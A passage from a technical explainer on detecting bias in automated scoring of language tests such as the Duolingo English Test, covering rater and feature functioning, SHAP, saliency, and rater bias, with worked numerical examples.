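Duolingo's writing engine has a correlation of 0.85. At that level, even an engine with no DRF would exceed the threshold for any group whose mean is more than about two thirds of a standard deviation from the overall mean. Some L1 groups could easily be that far away.

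An engine can have no DRF and still be useless. The random engine gives the same average score to responses of every quality, so responses of equal quality also get equal average scores.

The fourth engine has the opposite problem. It scores people by geography, but its overall score difference is almost zero because it gives each group roughly the right average. A German speaker with poor English gets a high score, and a Japanese speaker with excellent English gets a low one. Controlling for quality reveals this bias.

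The SMDs in the table do expose it, but only because of how Loukina and colleagues calculate them. They first convert the human and machine scores separately to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The geographical engine's scores vary little, so this conversion stretches them and exaggerates the differences between groups. Without the conversion, the SMDs would be close to zero. In the earlier shrinkage example, the same conversion would remove the SMDs, because that engine only rescales the human scores. Test makers who report an SMD should therefore say how they calculated it.

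An SMD caused by shrinkage can still matter. In the simulation with more noise, the average for German speakers falls from 3.35 to 3.16, which could affect a university that compares applicants scored by people with applicants scored by the engine. Loukina and colleagues recommend making the engine more accurate in general, especially at the ends of the scale. Looking for something unusual in how it handles German speakers would not help.

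Shrinkage can also hide real DRF. If the engine in the shrinkage example gave the higher-scoring group an extra 0.1 points, the group's average would match its human average, but its members would get 0.1 points more than others for equally good responses. When Loukina and colleagues tested a real speech engine, the difference from the human average and the difference for equally good responses had opposite signs for German speakers.

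Yang, Raković and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring*, found similar disagreements when they tried nine scoring methods on 20,626 essays by US school students. They compared economically disadvantaged students with others on 12 essay prompts. The table shows on how many prompts each measure found a significant difference for three of the methods:

| Scoring method | Overall score difference | Conditional score difference |
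|---|---|---|
| SKIPFLOW-LSTM, a neural network | 10 | 2 |
| RankSVM, which learns to rank essays | 4 | 0 |
| BERT (3 layers), a small language model | 0 | 3 |

The BERT method looks fairer than RankSVM by the overall difference but less fair by the conditional difference. The conditional difference is the relevant one for deciding whether equally good essays get equal scores.

### Agreement within groups and DIF on machine scores

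Casabianca and colleagues also suggest comparing how well the engine agrees with human raters within each group. The usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Poor agreement in one group is a reason to investigate, but it does not show whether the engine favors or disadvantages that group.

Agreement also depends on how much a group's scores vary. Suppose the engine's errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 in each of two groups. If human scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 in one group and 0.4 in the other, the correlations between machine and human scores are 0.89 and 0.71. The engine is equally accurate for both groups, but the second group's correlation is lower because people with similar scores are harder to rank.

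A constant penalty leaves the correlation within a group unchanged but lowers weighted kappa. Taking half a point off every essay in the first group would reduce kappa from about 0.89 to 0.76.

Another option is to treat a machine-scored task as an item and test it for DIF. The test matches people on ability, not on the quality of their responses, so the task will show DIF even with a perfect engine if speakers of one L1 write less well than others with the same overall score. An unfamiliar essay topic can have the same effect.

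Casabianca and colleagues therefore suggest running the DIF analysis on the human scores first and then on the machine scores. Suppose that, among people with equal overall scores, the focal group is 0.10 points behind on the human scores and 0.25 behind on the machine scores. The change of scorer accounts for about 0.15 points. If the gap is 0.25 with both, there is DIF but no sign that the engine treats the group differently from the human raters. The analyst should match people on the same overall score both times, because replacing human scores with machine scores in the total would change which people are matched.

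### Language models as raters

Researchers have begun to fit the many-facet Rasch model to scores from language models. Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, had ten models and two certified human raters score 120 Chinese essays by 30 US college students. The models ranged from ChatGPT 3.5 to Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek R1, and newer ones have since replaced them.

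Gemini 2.0 was the harshest rater, with a severity of 1.25 logits, and one human rater was the most lenient, at −0.81. On the 0-to-6 scale, their average scores were about 2.5 and 3.9, respectively. The other human rater was at −0.20, and eight of the ten models were between −0.37 and 0.23.

Jiao and colleagues tested for overall severity and centrality but did not compare groups of students, so none of this is evidence of DRF. If Gemini 2.0 is equally harsh on everyone, a test maker can correct its scores with a single adjustment. But a model with an overall severity of zero could still be too harsh on one L1 group and too lenient on another.

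Their design would suit a DRF analysis, because every rater scored every essay, but the sample is small. With two groups of 15 students, the difference in a model's severity between the groups would have a standard error of about 0.22 logits, so only a difference of more than about 0.4 logits would be statistically significant.

Having ten language models and only two humans would also complicate a DRF analysis. The software sets the average severity of all the raters to zero, and it could do the same with their group terms. Suppose all ten models were 0.3 logits harsher on one L1 group, while the humans were fair. The average group term would be 0.25, so each model would appear to be only 0.05 logits too harsh and each human 0.25 logits too lenient, which would make the humans look more biased than the models. Setting the human raters' terms to zero avoids this mistake if the humans really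 are fair.

A model can also match a human rater overall while differing on parts of the rubric. In *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 conference study, a language model had about the same overall severity as a human expert but was more lenient on the development of ideas and harsher on language conventions. This interaction between rater and scoring criterion would not by itself put any group at a disadvantage, because every writer gains on ideas and loses on conventions.

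However, giving the criteria different weights could produce DRF. Suppose human raters average the two criteria, while a model gives conventions 60% of the weight. A writer with a 4 for ideas and a 2 for conventions gets a 3 from the humans and a 2.8 from the model. A writer with two 3s gets a 3 from both. If the first pattern is typical of one L1 group, the model will tend to give that group lower scores than the human raters do.

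A DRF check also applies only to the version of the engine that the analyst tested. Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, describes a 2025 study by Huang and Wilson in which prompt design affected how comparable a language model's scores were across student groups. Changing a few lines of instructions could therefore introduce or remove DRF. Test makers should repeat the check whenever they change the model or the prompt.

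### Equal averages and unequal precision

All the DRF checks so far compare average scores. Gui points out that an engine can give two groups the same average for equally good responses and still score one group much less precisely.

Suppose a university requires a writing score of 4, and the engine's errors average zero in both groups but have a standard deviation of 0.3 in one and 0.6 in the other. A writer who deserves a 4.5 has about a 5% chance of falling below the requirement in the first group and a 20% chance in the second. A writer who deserves a 3.5 has the same chances of meeting it by mistake. The second group may gain as many places as it loses, but its strongest applicants are more likely to be wrongly rejected than those in the first group.

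Gui describes several studies that found such differences. In a 2019 study by Wilson and colleagues, automated scoring required two essay prompts per genre to reach a reliability of 0.90 for most students, but four or five for struggling writers. In 2022, Chen and colleagues found that automated scoring was less reliable than human scoring for struggling students and more reliable for the others. An engine could therefore make scores more precise on average but less precise for struggling writers.

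To check for this, an analyst can compare the size of the engine's errors across groups. Loukina and colleagues use overall score accuracy, the share of the variation in squared errors, (M − H)², that group membership explains. But squared errors mix imprecision with bias. An engine that takes exactly 0.3 points off every essay has the same average squared error as one whose errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.3.

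The group terms in the score-level regression capture the average bias, and the analyst can then compare how widely the remaining errors spread in each group. A wider spread in one group may come from the human ratings, since raters may agree less about that group's responses. Having two people rate some responses from every group would help show whether the engine or the raters are less consistent.

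## Checking the features behind a score

When an engine builds its score from measured features, analysts can test each feature for bias as well as the total score. Differential feature functioning (DFF) occurs when a feature takes different values across groups for responses of equal quality. Zhang, Dorans and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea in *Differential Feature Functioning in Automated Essay Scoring*, where they applied the reasoning of DIF to the features of e-rater, ETS's essay-scoring engine. The analyst tests features instead of items, and matches responses on quality instead of people on ability as in DIF.

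Suppose the feature is words per second, and human raters have scored 300 spoken responses from two L1 groups:

| Human rating | Reference group: responses | Reference group: words per second | Focal group: responses | Focal group: words per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 1.6 | 60 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 60 | 2.0 | 60 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 50 | 2.4 | 30 | 2.1 |

The focal group speaks more slowly at every rating. The analyst averages the three gaps, weighting each by the number of focal-group responses at that rating, and gets 0.18 words per second. If the feature has a standard deviation of 0.6, the DFF is −0.3 standard deviations. Dividing by the standard deviation lets the analyst compare features with different units. Without matching on rating, the gap would be 0.29 words per second, but over a third of that comes from the focal group having fewer highly rated responses.

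The score-level regression for DRF can replace the table, with a feature in place of the machine score and no interaction term:

F = b₀ + b₁G + b₂H + error

The feature F and the human rating H are in standard deviation units. The coefficient b₁ of the group variable G measures the DFF. An analyst who suspects that the gap grows with quality, as it does in the table, should put the interaction term back.

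### Which differences belong in the score

Some DFF by L1 is to be expected, because a writer's first language influences their organization, sentence complexity, errors and word choice in English (*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, 2026). As with DIF, the question is whether a difference is relevant to the skill being tested. Four of the features that Naismith and colleagues list for the Duolingo English Test raise different problems.

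Words per second is a measure of fluency, since people who have to search for words speak more slowly. But people also differ in how fast they talk in their own language. If speakers of one first language habitually talk more slowly and keep that habit in English, their words per second will be lower even when listeners find them just as fluent. The same would apply to any difference in speaking rate between men and women.

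The share of advanced words, those at the top two levels of the Common European Framework, may favor speakers of Spanish or French because many of these words have similar forms in those languages. This is arguably fair, because the test measures how much English people know, regardless of how hard it was to learn. But the feature counts an advanced word whether or not the writer uses it well. Shell text, memorized phrases that fit almost any topic, could also raise the share. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, examined shell text after e-rater's average scores for some demographic groups on the GRE, a graduate admissions test, differed notably from human averages.

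Sentence-tree depth is harder to defend. The tree links each word to the word it depends on, so a sentence with clauses inside other clauses has a deep tree. Handling such sentences is part of knowing grammar, but a deeper tree doesn't always mean better writing. If schools in one country teach students to write long, layered sentences, those students may get higher depth values for essays that human raters consider no better. A gender difference could arise if men more often argued a point and women more often told a story on the same prompt.

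A group difference is harder to justify in the speech recognizer's confidence than in any other feature. An unfamiliar accent can lower confidence even when human listeners understand the speaker easily, and a recognizer trained mostly on men's voices could have the same problem with women's.

### Gaps that cancel

Suppose an engine combines two features, each in standard deviation units:

score = 0.4 × lexis + 0.6 × accuracy

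Among responses of equal quality, the focal group is 0.3 higher on lexis and 0.2 lower on accuracy. The gap in the score is then:

0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × (−0.2) = 0.12 − 0.12 = 0

A score-level check for DRF finds nothing, although both features have DFF. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) makes the more general point that when a classifier's overall results are equal for two groups, each feature does not necessarily contribute equally in both groups.

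This can be fair. If human raters also give vocabulary 40% of the weight and accuracy 60%, then responses with the same rating have the same weighted total, so a group that is 0.3 stronger in vocabulary at a given rating must be 0.2 weaker in accuracy. The features then measure a real difference in the group's strengths, and the engine combines them as the raters do.

Alternatively, both features could be wrong. The lexis feature might give the group credit for advanced words that its members misuse, while the error detector might count correct regional English as mistakes. The two errors would cancel on average across the group, but a member who uses few advanced words would lose points for regional English without gaining many for vocabulary.

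To distinguish these cases, human raters can score lexis and accuracy separately, and the analyst can then compare the groups on each feature among responses with the same human rating for that trait. If the gap in the lexis feature disappears when lexis ratings are equal, the group has the stronger vocabulary. If the gap remains, the feature overestimates the group's vocabulary.

The cancellation also depends on the exact weights:

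| Weight of lexis | Weight of accuracy | Score gap for the focal group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.15 |

This matters in practice because Duolingo has separate scoring models for different task types, and retraining a model can change its weights. The task can matter even if the weights stay the same. Describing a photograph takes mostly everyday words, so the focal group's advantage on lexis might shrink from 0.3 to 0.1. With the original weights, the group would then score 0.08 too low.

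The two faulty features would also stop offsetting each other if developers fixed only one. The focal group would score 0.12 too high if they fixed the error detector but not the lexis feature.

### What SHAP contributions add

Real engines are often more complicated than a weighted sum. According to Burstein and colleagues, Duolingo's scoring can use models such as XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, so the effect of one feature may depend on the values of the others. The company explains scores with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides each score into contributions from the individual features. Analysts can add up these contributions by component, such as grammar or vocabulary.

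For example, suppose the average essay scores 3 and a particular essay scores 4. If we start from average feature values and change only lexis to this essay's value, the prediction rises by 0.2. Changing only accuracy raises it by 0.4, and changing both raises it by 1. Lexis therefore adds 0.2 if it is changed first and 0.6 if it is changed second. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so lexis contributes 0.4 and accuracy 0.6, which add up to the one-point difference.

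A feature's DFF shows how far its values differ between groups, and SHAP shows how much that difference affects the score. If speaking faster than 2.5 words per second earns no extra credit, a difference in speed among very fast speakers doesn't change their scores, but the same difference among slow speakers might lower the slower group's scores. Using both measures helps analysts decide which of many small gaps to investigate when there are dozens of features and several L1 groups.

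*Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) describes a version of these contributions that adds up to the difference between two groups' average predictions. On a test, that difference is impact, so analysts studying DRF should compare contributions among responses of equal quality. In the cancellation example, they would find +0.12 for lexis and −0.12 for accuracy.

SHAP does not identify the original cause of a difference. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) points out that dividing a disparity among features ignores possible causal links between them. For instance, a poor microphone may cause the recognizer to miss words, which changes the vocabulary and grammar features. SHAP would then attribute the difference to vocabulary and grammar, although the microphone caused it.

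### DFF in a pronunciation scorer

*Developing an Automatic Pronunciation Scorer* (Cai, Naismith and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few published DFF analyses of a language test. All six authors worked for Duolingo and wanted a better pronunciation feature for the company's speaking engine, which had relied on the speech recognizer's confidence scores.

Cai and colleagues' scorer first transcribes the speech and divides the recording into segments. A neural network then compares each sound with patterns learned from a variety of speakers, combines the results across words and longer stretches of speech, and predicts a score. The team trained and tested the scorer on 2,624 speech samples from 1,312 test takers, each sample about 30 seconds long. Experts had rated the pronunciation in these samples from 1 to 6. The rank correlation between the new scorer and the human ratings was 0.82,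 compared with 0.72 for a speech recognizer's confidence and 0.86 between two human raters.

Cai and colleagues then ran the DFF regression above for 16 groupings, matching on the human pronunciation rating. They compared men with women, Windows users with Mac users, and each of 14 language groups with everyone else. The language groups were mostly families, such as Romance or Turkic, with German and English listed separately.

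The article reports no DFF by gender. Two of the 14 language groups got significantly lower scores than other speakers with the same human ratings. One was the Indo-Aryan group, which includes speakers of Hindi, Urdu and Bengali. Every scorer in the comparison, including Microsoft's commercial one, also gave Windows users lower scores than Mac users with the same human ratings.

The language results are less certain than the Windows result. With 14 tests at the 5% level, there is about a 15% chance of at least two significant results even if the scorer is fair to every group. But the test could easily miss a small bias. By a rough calculation, with only 186 responses from the Indo-Aryan group, a gap had to be at least 0.09 standard deviations to be significant. Grouping languages by family could also hide a bias against Bengali speakers, for example, by averaging their results with those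 of Hindi and Urdu speakers.

Cai and colleagues suggest that the scorer learned to associate poor audio with poor pronunciation, because Windows recordings were slightly noisier and Windows users' human ratings averaged almost half a standard deviation lower. The new scorer had a larger Windows gap than the others, which fits this explanation. But scorers not trained on these ratings also showed a gap, so noise may also lower scores directly, or adjusting for imperfect human ratings may not have removed all of the real difference in pronunciation.

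The explanation for the language gaps is similar but weaker. The Indo-Aryan group's average human rating was only 0.14 standard deviations below everyone else's, so the scorer had little basis for associating the accent with low scores. Cai and colleagues also mention that the recognizer may work less well for some groups.

They wrote that these limitations had to be addressed before the scorer went into use. According to Duolingo's *New research in Language Learning*, a blog post about the study, the company balanced the training data across devices and language backgrounds, simulated different recording conditions, and added accented speech with estimated scores. The speaking engine now uses an updated version of the scorer. The changes are sensible, but the post gives no new DFF results to show how well they worked. Any bias in the estimated scores could also pass into the new scorer.

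### Scorers without named features

The pronunciation scorer is itself a neural network, and its internal values aren't labeled as properties such as "stress" or "vowel length." A DFF check can show that the scorer's output is too low for a group, but not which aspect of the speech is responsible. The same is true of the coherence feature in Duolingo's writing engine, which comes from a language model.

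Duolingo limits the damage such a feature can do by letting each feature from a language model affect only one component of the score, such as coherence (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026, *Inside the Scorer*). Analysts can then compare that feature with human ratings of the same component. The engines still analyze many language features, according to Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers* (2026).

If a language model scores essays directly from their text, analysts can still check for DRF but have no features to test for DFF. They can measure spelling errors or tree depth separately and check whether these explain the gap between groups. For example, the focal group's deficit might fall from 0.2 points to 0.05 once a regression accounts for spelling errors. Spelling would then be a possible cause of the gap, but the model may instead be responding to something else common in essays with many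 errors.

Another option is to build named features back into the scoring system. *EssayCBM* (2025) describes a system that first rates eight aspects of an essay, such as its thesis and use of evidence, then calculates the grade from those ratings alone. Analysts could test each rating for DFF, but a model's "evidence" rating may partly depend on the essay's other qualities.

Huang and colleagues found signs of this problem in 25 language models. They took good essays from an English test for college students in Taiwan and had another language model damage each one in a single respect, such as grammar or vocabulary. They then compared a scoring model's internal activity for the good and damaged versions to estimate a direction for each respect. Finally, they pushed the activity in one of these directions while the model scored a damaged essay.

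If the model scored grammar separately, the grammar direction should raise the score of an essay with damaged grammar more than the vocabulary direction does. On average, the matching direction raised scores by only 0.007 points more than a mismatched one, less than 2% of its effect. The scoring models were small, with at most about 10 billion parameters, and their scores had a median correlation of only 0.41 with human scores. Larger models trained for scoring may separate the criteria better. Human raters also let their overall impression influence their ratings of separate criteria, so the models may have learned this pattern from people.

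### Saliency as a substitute

Saliency methods estimate how much each word contributed to a model's output. A basic version uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if the model's internal representation of a word changed slightly. Integrated gradients adds up these effects along a path from a blank baseline to the actual text, so the words' contributions sum to the difference between the text's score and the baseline's score. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) notes that this sum equals the text's whole score if the baseline's score is zero.

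An analyst could group the words and compare their contributions across L1 groups, much as with SHAP. Suppose that, for essays with a human score of 4, a language model gives the reference group an average of 4.0 and the focal group 3.7. If misspelled words lower the score by 0.1 points in the reference group and 0.3 in the focal group, spelling seems to account for 0.2 of the 0.3-point gap.

This estimate can be badly wrong. Most current language models learn to predict the next word, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains that such models have never learned what a blank word means. The analyst therefore has to choose an artificial baseline, and the estimated contributions depend on that choice. Models trained to fill in masked words can use the mask as a baseline, because they have seen it many times in training.

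Missing words cause a further problem because they can't receive a contribution. Speakers of languages without articles, for example, often leave out "the" and "a," and the method has to assign the effect of these errors to neighboring words. Organization is also hard to locate in individual words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also calculates contributions for pairs of words and longer spans, which helps with combinations of words but not with missing ones. It tests the explanations on a small model, BERT, and on two tasks much simpler than essay scoring.

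Saliency also requires the analyst to choose which named features to compare, because a word's contribution in one essay has no obvious counterpart in another. A bias outside those features will go unnoticed. Gradient methods also require the model's internals, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of language models, describes gradients as a quick way to screen for effects before running more demanding experiments. For essay scoring, researchers could then correct the spelling in essays from both groups and have the language model and human raters score the corrected versions.

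Suppose the corrections raise the focal group's average by 0.4 points when the model scores the essays and 0.2 when people do, while the reference group's average rises by 0.1 and 0.05, respectively. The model then penalizes misspellings more than people do by 0.2 points in the focal group and 0.05 in the reference group. The difference, 0.15 points, is the part of the original 0.3-point gap explained by the model's extra penalty, somewhat less than the saliency estimate. This experiment needs no access to the model's internals, but the edits must change only the spelling. Huang and colleagues had two trained raters check all 104 of their damaged essays. Both raters identified the intended fault every time, but the edits could still have changed something else.

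## What controlling for response quality can and cannot do

A DRF check compares the machine scores of responses that human raters scored equally. The argument behind it is short:

- Human scores measure the quality of responses.
- They measure it equally well for every group.
- If two groups get different machine scores for responses with equal human scores, the engine must be biased.

Human scores contain random error, and raters can be biased. Either problem can make a fair engine look biased or hide the bias of an unfair one.

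### How random error creates a false gap

Let T be the true quality of a response, and let the human score H be T plus a random error that averages zero. Within one group, the slope of the line that best predicts T from H is the variance of T divided by the variance of H. This ratio is r, the reliability of the human score within that group. The line also passes through the group's average quality, μ, so the expected quality of a response from group g with human score H is:

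E[T | H, g] = μ + r(H − μ) = rH + (1 − r)μ

The best estimate of a response's quality lies between its own score and its group's average. A score far above the average is more likely to be too high than too low.

Suppose r is 0.8 and average quality is 3.6 in the reference group and 3.0 in the focal group. Among responses with a human score of 4, the expected quality is:

Reference group: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3.6 = 3.92

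Focal group: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 3.80

An engine that measures true quality without bias will give these two sets of responses averages of 3.92 and 3.80. The analyst sees a gap of 0.12 points against the focal group and may conclude that the engine is unfair. In general, the false gap is (1 − r) times the difference between the group means, and it always makes the engine look biased against the lower-scoring group. The false gap can also hide real bias, because the check would find no gap if the engine gave the focal group 0.12 points too much.

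Collecting more responses doesn't remove a false gap between groups, and it makes the gap more likely to be mistaken for a real one. If machine scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points among responses with the same human score, a false gap of 0.12 points is 1.7 standard errors from zero with 100 responses per group and 5.4 with 1,000.

The formula uses reliability within L1 groups, which is usually lower than the reliability test makers publish. Two human raters' scores on the Duolingo English Test's writing tasks had a correlation of 0.87, which estimates the reliability of one rating across all test takers. If differences between L1 groups made up a fifth of the variation in human scores, reliability within the groups would be about 0.84, because there would be less real variation but the same amount of error.

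Human scores can also be more reliable for one group than for another. If two groups both average 3, but r is 0.8 in the first and 0.6 in the second, the expected quality at a human score of 5 is 4.6 in the first group and 4.2 in the second. At a score of 1, it is 1.4 and 1.8. A fair engine would then seem to favor the first group's strong writers and the second group's weak ones. To check whether this could be happening, analysts can compare how well human raters agree with each other in each group, as Casabianca and colleagues advise.

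Coarse score bands make matching worse. For example, an analyst might combine human scores of 3 and 4 because few responses have either score. If 55% of the reference group's responses in this band are 4s and 35% of the focal group's are, an engine that reproduces every human score exactly will average 3.55 for the reference group and 3.35 for the focal group, a gap of 0.20 that comes entirely from combining the scores.

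### Correcting for the error

The simplest remedy is to average several ratings of each response. With k raters, reliability rises from r to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). In the example, two raters reduce the false gap from 0.12 to 0.07, and four reduce it to 0.04. Collecting several ratings of every response is expensive, but the analyst can get much of the benefit from a statistical correction that needs a second rating for only some of the responses.

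Johnson and McCaffrey (2023) describe two such corrections in *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement*. One, errors-in-variables regression, uses the second ratings to estimate how much error the human scores contain, then removes that error from the calculation of the slope.

In the example, suppose human scores have a variance of 0.80 within each group, of which 0.16 is error. The analyst can estimate the 0.16 by taking half the average squared difference between two ratings of the same response. The covariance between machine and human scores is 0.64. The gap between the groups is their difference in average machine scores minus the slope times their difference in average human scores, both of which are 0.6 here:

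| Method | Slope | Gap at equal quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.8 | 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Errors-in-variables regression | 0.64 / (0.80 − 0.16) = 1 | 0.6 − 1 × 0.6 = 0 |

The other correction is a structural equation model, which treats true quality as an unobserved variable behind both the human and the machine scores. It tests whether the line relating machine scores to true quality has the same slope and intercept in every group, and whether the machine scores scatter equally around that line. It can detect unequal precision as well as unequal averages, but it relies more heavily on the scores being normally distributed.

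Johnson and McCaffrey tried both methods on three reading questions for middle school students, each with more than 16,000 answers. About 5% of the answers had a second human rating. The engine was deliberately crude and predicted scores from the pairs of letters in each answer. On the second question, the difference between racial and ethnic groups was significant in the structural equation model but not in the regression (p = 0.13).

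Both methods showed clear differences on the third question, which asked students to argue which of two positions was more persuasive. For answers of equal quality, Asian students scored about 0.22 points higher on a four-point scale than American Indian and Alaska Native students. This was partly because Asian students more often repeated words from the question, which raised the engine's scores. They also used more distinct letter pairs (127 on average, against 82), which alone added about 0.07 points.

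The corrections assume that the two raters' errors are independent. If a noisy recording misleads both raters in the same way, their scores will look more reliable than they are and the correction will be too small. The engine's errors must also be independent of the raters' errors, so the analyst should use responses the engine was not trained on. For small L1 groups, the estimates may be too uncertain to be useful. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) proposes a method that is more robust in small samples.

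### When the engine copies its raters

None of these corrections removes rater bias. Johnson and McCaffrey define true quality as the average score that all possible raters would give, so a bias all the raters share counts as part of the quality. They state this assumption and say that test makers must first check that the human ratings are fair.

Suppose raters take 0.3 points off every response from the focal group. An engine that learns to reproduce their scores takes off 0.3 points too, so a DRF check that matches responses on human score shows no gap. A fair engine would fail this check because it would give 4.3 to a focal-group response that raters scored 4, but 4 to a reference-group response with the same human score. The analyst would conclude that the engine favors the focal group.

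If developers then adjusted the fair engine to remove this gap, they would make it unfair. Johnson and McCaffrey tested an adjustment that penalizes an engine during training for differing from human scores by group. On the third reading question, it removed most of the group differences, and the share of variation in true human scores that the engine explained fell only from 0.62 to 0.60. The method is useful if the raters are fair, but if they are biased, it makes the engine reproduce their bias more closely.

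Casabianca and colleagues note that a language model scoring from written instructions doesn't predict human ratings unless developers fine-tune it on them. It may therefore not share the raters' bias, but it can have its own biases from its training text. A gap between its scores and the human scores could come from the model or the raters.

There is good evidence that raters' backgrounds affect how they score speech. In *Raters' L2 background as a potential source of bias*, Winke, Gass and Myford (2013) had 107 raters score 432 speech samples from 72 TOEFL test takers, split equally among Spanish, Chinese and Korean speakers. Raters who had learned Spanish were significantly more lenient toward Spanish speakers, and raters who had learned Chinese were more lenient toward Chinese speakers. All the raters had received four hours of initial training.

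Untrained raters vary more than trained ones. In *The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment* (2019), 82 untrained raters judged 112 speech samples. About 20% of the variation in their scores was related to their backgrounds and attitudes, and brief training greatly reduced the influence of these factors. Some of that variation reflects how harsh or lenient raters are overall, which isn't DRF.

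Raters' judgments can also shift with the situation. In *Testing the malleability of teachers' judgments of second language speech*, researchers induced a negative bias in language teachers before the teachers rated recordings. Native-speaking teachers then gave lower ratings for accent, comprehensibility and the accuracy of vowels and consonants. Non-native teachers rated the speakers favorably on all five measures.

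Bogorevich (2018) found no difference in severity between native and non-native English-speaking teachers. But only ten teachers took part, scoring 12 recordings, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Opposite biases could also have cancelled out in the average. The non-native teachers knew Russian accents better and the native teachers knew Arabic and Chinese accents better, so each group could have been more lenient toward the accents it knew.

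These studies mostly show differences between raters, so they can't rule out a bias that all raters share. Many programs also check their raters with benchmark responses, which experts have scored in advance. Measurement Inc.'s *The Quest for Consistency* recommends this as an external reference for accuracy. This check works well for catching raters who disagree with the experts, but it can't catch a bias that the experts share.

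### Other ways to hold quality equal

Matching students on their scores from other sections of the test avoids relying on the raters at all. *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?* (Kwako, Wan and colleagues, 2023) took 15,000 US school students who were learning English, matched them on a combined score for listening, reading and writing, and compared nine L1 groups with Spanish speakers on spoken answers.

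Among students in grades 9 to 12 with similar scores on the other sections, the L1 groups differed from Spanish speakers by an average of 0.196 standard deviations in human speaking scores, which the study classes as moderate DIF. Scoring with BERT, which the researchers had trained on the human scores, increased the average difference by only 0.025. The human and BERT results did not differ significantly for any L1 group. If analysts had matched students on the human speaking scores, they would have found almost no problem with the engine, because nearly all of the difference was already in those scores.

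But that difference may not be rater bias. Most of the other groups did better than Spanish speakers, and they may speak English better than their reading, listening and writing scores suggest. The average also leaves out the direction of each difference, so chance inflates it somewhat.

BERT had only automatic transcripts, not the students' voices, so Kwako and colleagues infer that students with identical transcripts could not have received different BERT scores because of their gender or L1. This is correct, but the human raters could still have been biased. If the raters marked down an accent whose speakers also tended to use certain words, BERT could learn to give lower scores to answers containing those words.

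Matching on other sections also has a statistical problem, because those sections measure different skills. Suppose the focal group is 0.6 standard deviations behind in both reading and speaking, and the two skills correlate at 0.7 within each group. Among people with equal reading scores, the focal group will still be 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.18 standard deviations behind in speaking, and even a fair engine would show that gap.

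Something like this may have affected the results for grades 2 and 3, where speakers of Mayan languages got lower speaking scores than matched Spanish speakers. Their scores on the other sections averaged 0.74 points lower, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 0.9, so imperfect matching could explain part of the gap. Marshallese speakers also got lower speaking scores, but their scores on the other sections were almost the same as Spanish speakers', so imperfect matching is a much weaker explanation for them.

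Another option is to have a panel of raters with different first languages score the responses. This prevents one accent preference from dominating, but the result depends on who is on the panel. If raters who know Spanish give Spanish speakers an extra 0.2 points, Spanish speakers gain 0.05 points when such raters make up a quarter of the panel and 0.10 when they make up half. The right mix is not obvious, and there may be no qualified raters for less common languages. Panel members who learned the same rubric from the same trainers may also share some biases.

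The mix of raters can also change over time. The PIE News reported on a petition claiming that raters in India now did almost all the scoring of TOEFL speaking. ETS disputed the petition's claims and said new raters receive the same rigorous training as existing ones. Xi and Mollaun (2009) had earlier studied trained and certified raters from India in *How Do Raters From India Perform in Scoring the TOEFL iBT*, and Winke and colleagues agree with them that training should address raters' language backgrounds. There is no reason to assume that raters in one country are less fair than raters in another. But if a new pool of raters treated an accent differently from the old one, an engine trained on the old scores could start to fail a DRF check without having changed.

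Researchers can also compare two versions of the same response, as in the spelling experiment described earlier. One speaker could record the same answer in two accents, or raters could score both a recording and its transcript. Each response then serves as its own control, so researchers don't need to match responses.

Changing only one feature is even harder in speech than in spelling. A speaker imitating an accent may also slow down or sound less confident. A transcript removes the accent, but also fluency and pronunciation, which a speaking test is supposed to measure. The results apply only to the altered feature, so an engine that treats two accents equally could still penalize one group's typical word choice.

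### What should count as quality

Even perfect ratings would not settle what raters should be rating, and accent is the clearest example. *Ratings of L2 Oral Performance in English*, a dissertation by Kang, distinguishes measurable features of pronunciation, which affect how easily people understand a speaker, from raters' backgrounds and stereotypes, which should not affect the score. In *Impact of rater characteristics and prosodic features of speaker*, 70 US undergraduates rated teaching assistants from other countries. They responded to relevant features of the speech, but their own backgrounds also biased their ratings substantially.

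The choice of quality measure can create an apparent bias. Suppose a rubric gives content 75% of the weight and intelligibility 25%. Two groups do equally well on content, but the focal group's true intelligibility is 0.4 points lower on average. Correct overall scores will then average 0.1 points lower for the focal group. An analyst who matches on content alone will find this gap and may call the engine biased, although it applied the rubric as written.

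Controlling for response quality can also hide bias. Suppose the raters find the accent unfamiliar and score the focal group 0.8 points lower on intelligibility when the difference should be 0.4. The group then loses 0.2 points overall, twice what it should. If the engine reproduces those scores and the analyst matches test takers on the raters' overall score, the check will show no gap.

Whether 0.4 or 0.8 is correct depends partly on the listener. Someone who has studied Spanish may understand a Spanish speaker better than other listeners, so the more lenient raters in the study by Winke and colleagues may not have been wrong. For a university admissions test, the relevant listeners are probably the lecturers and students the test taker will meet, many of whom are not native English speakers either.

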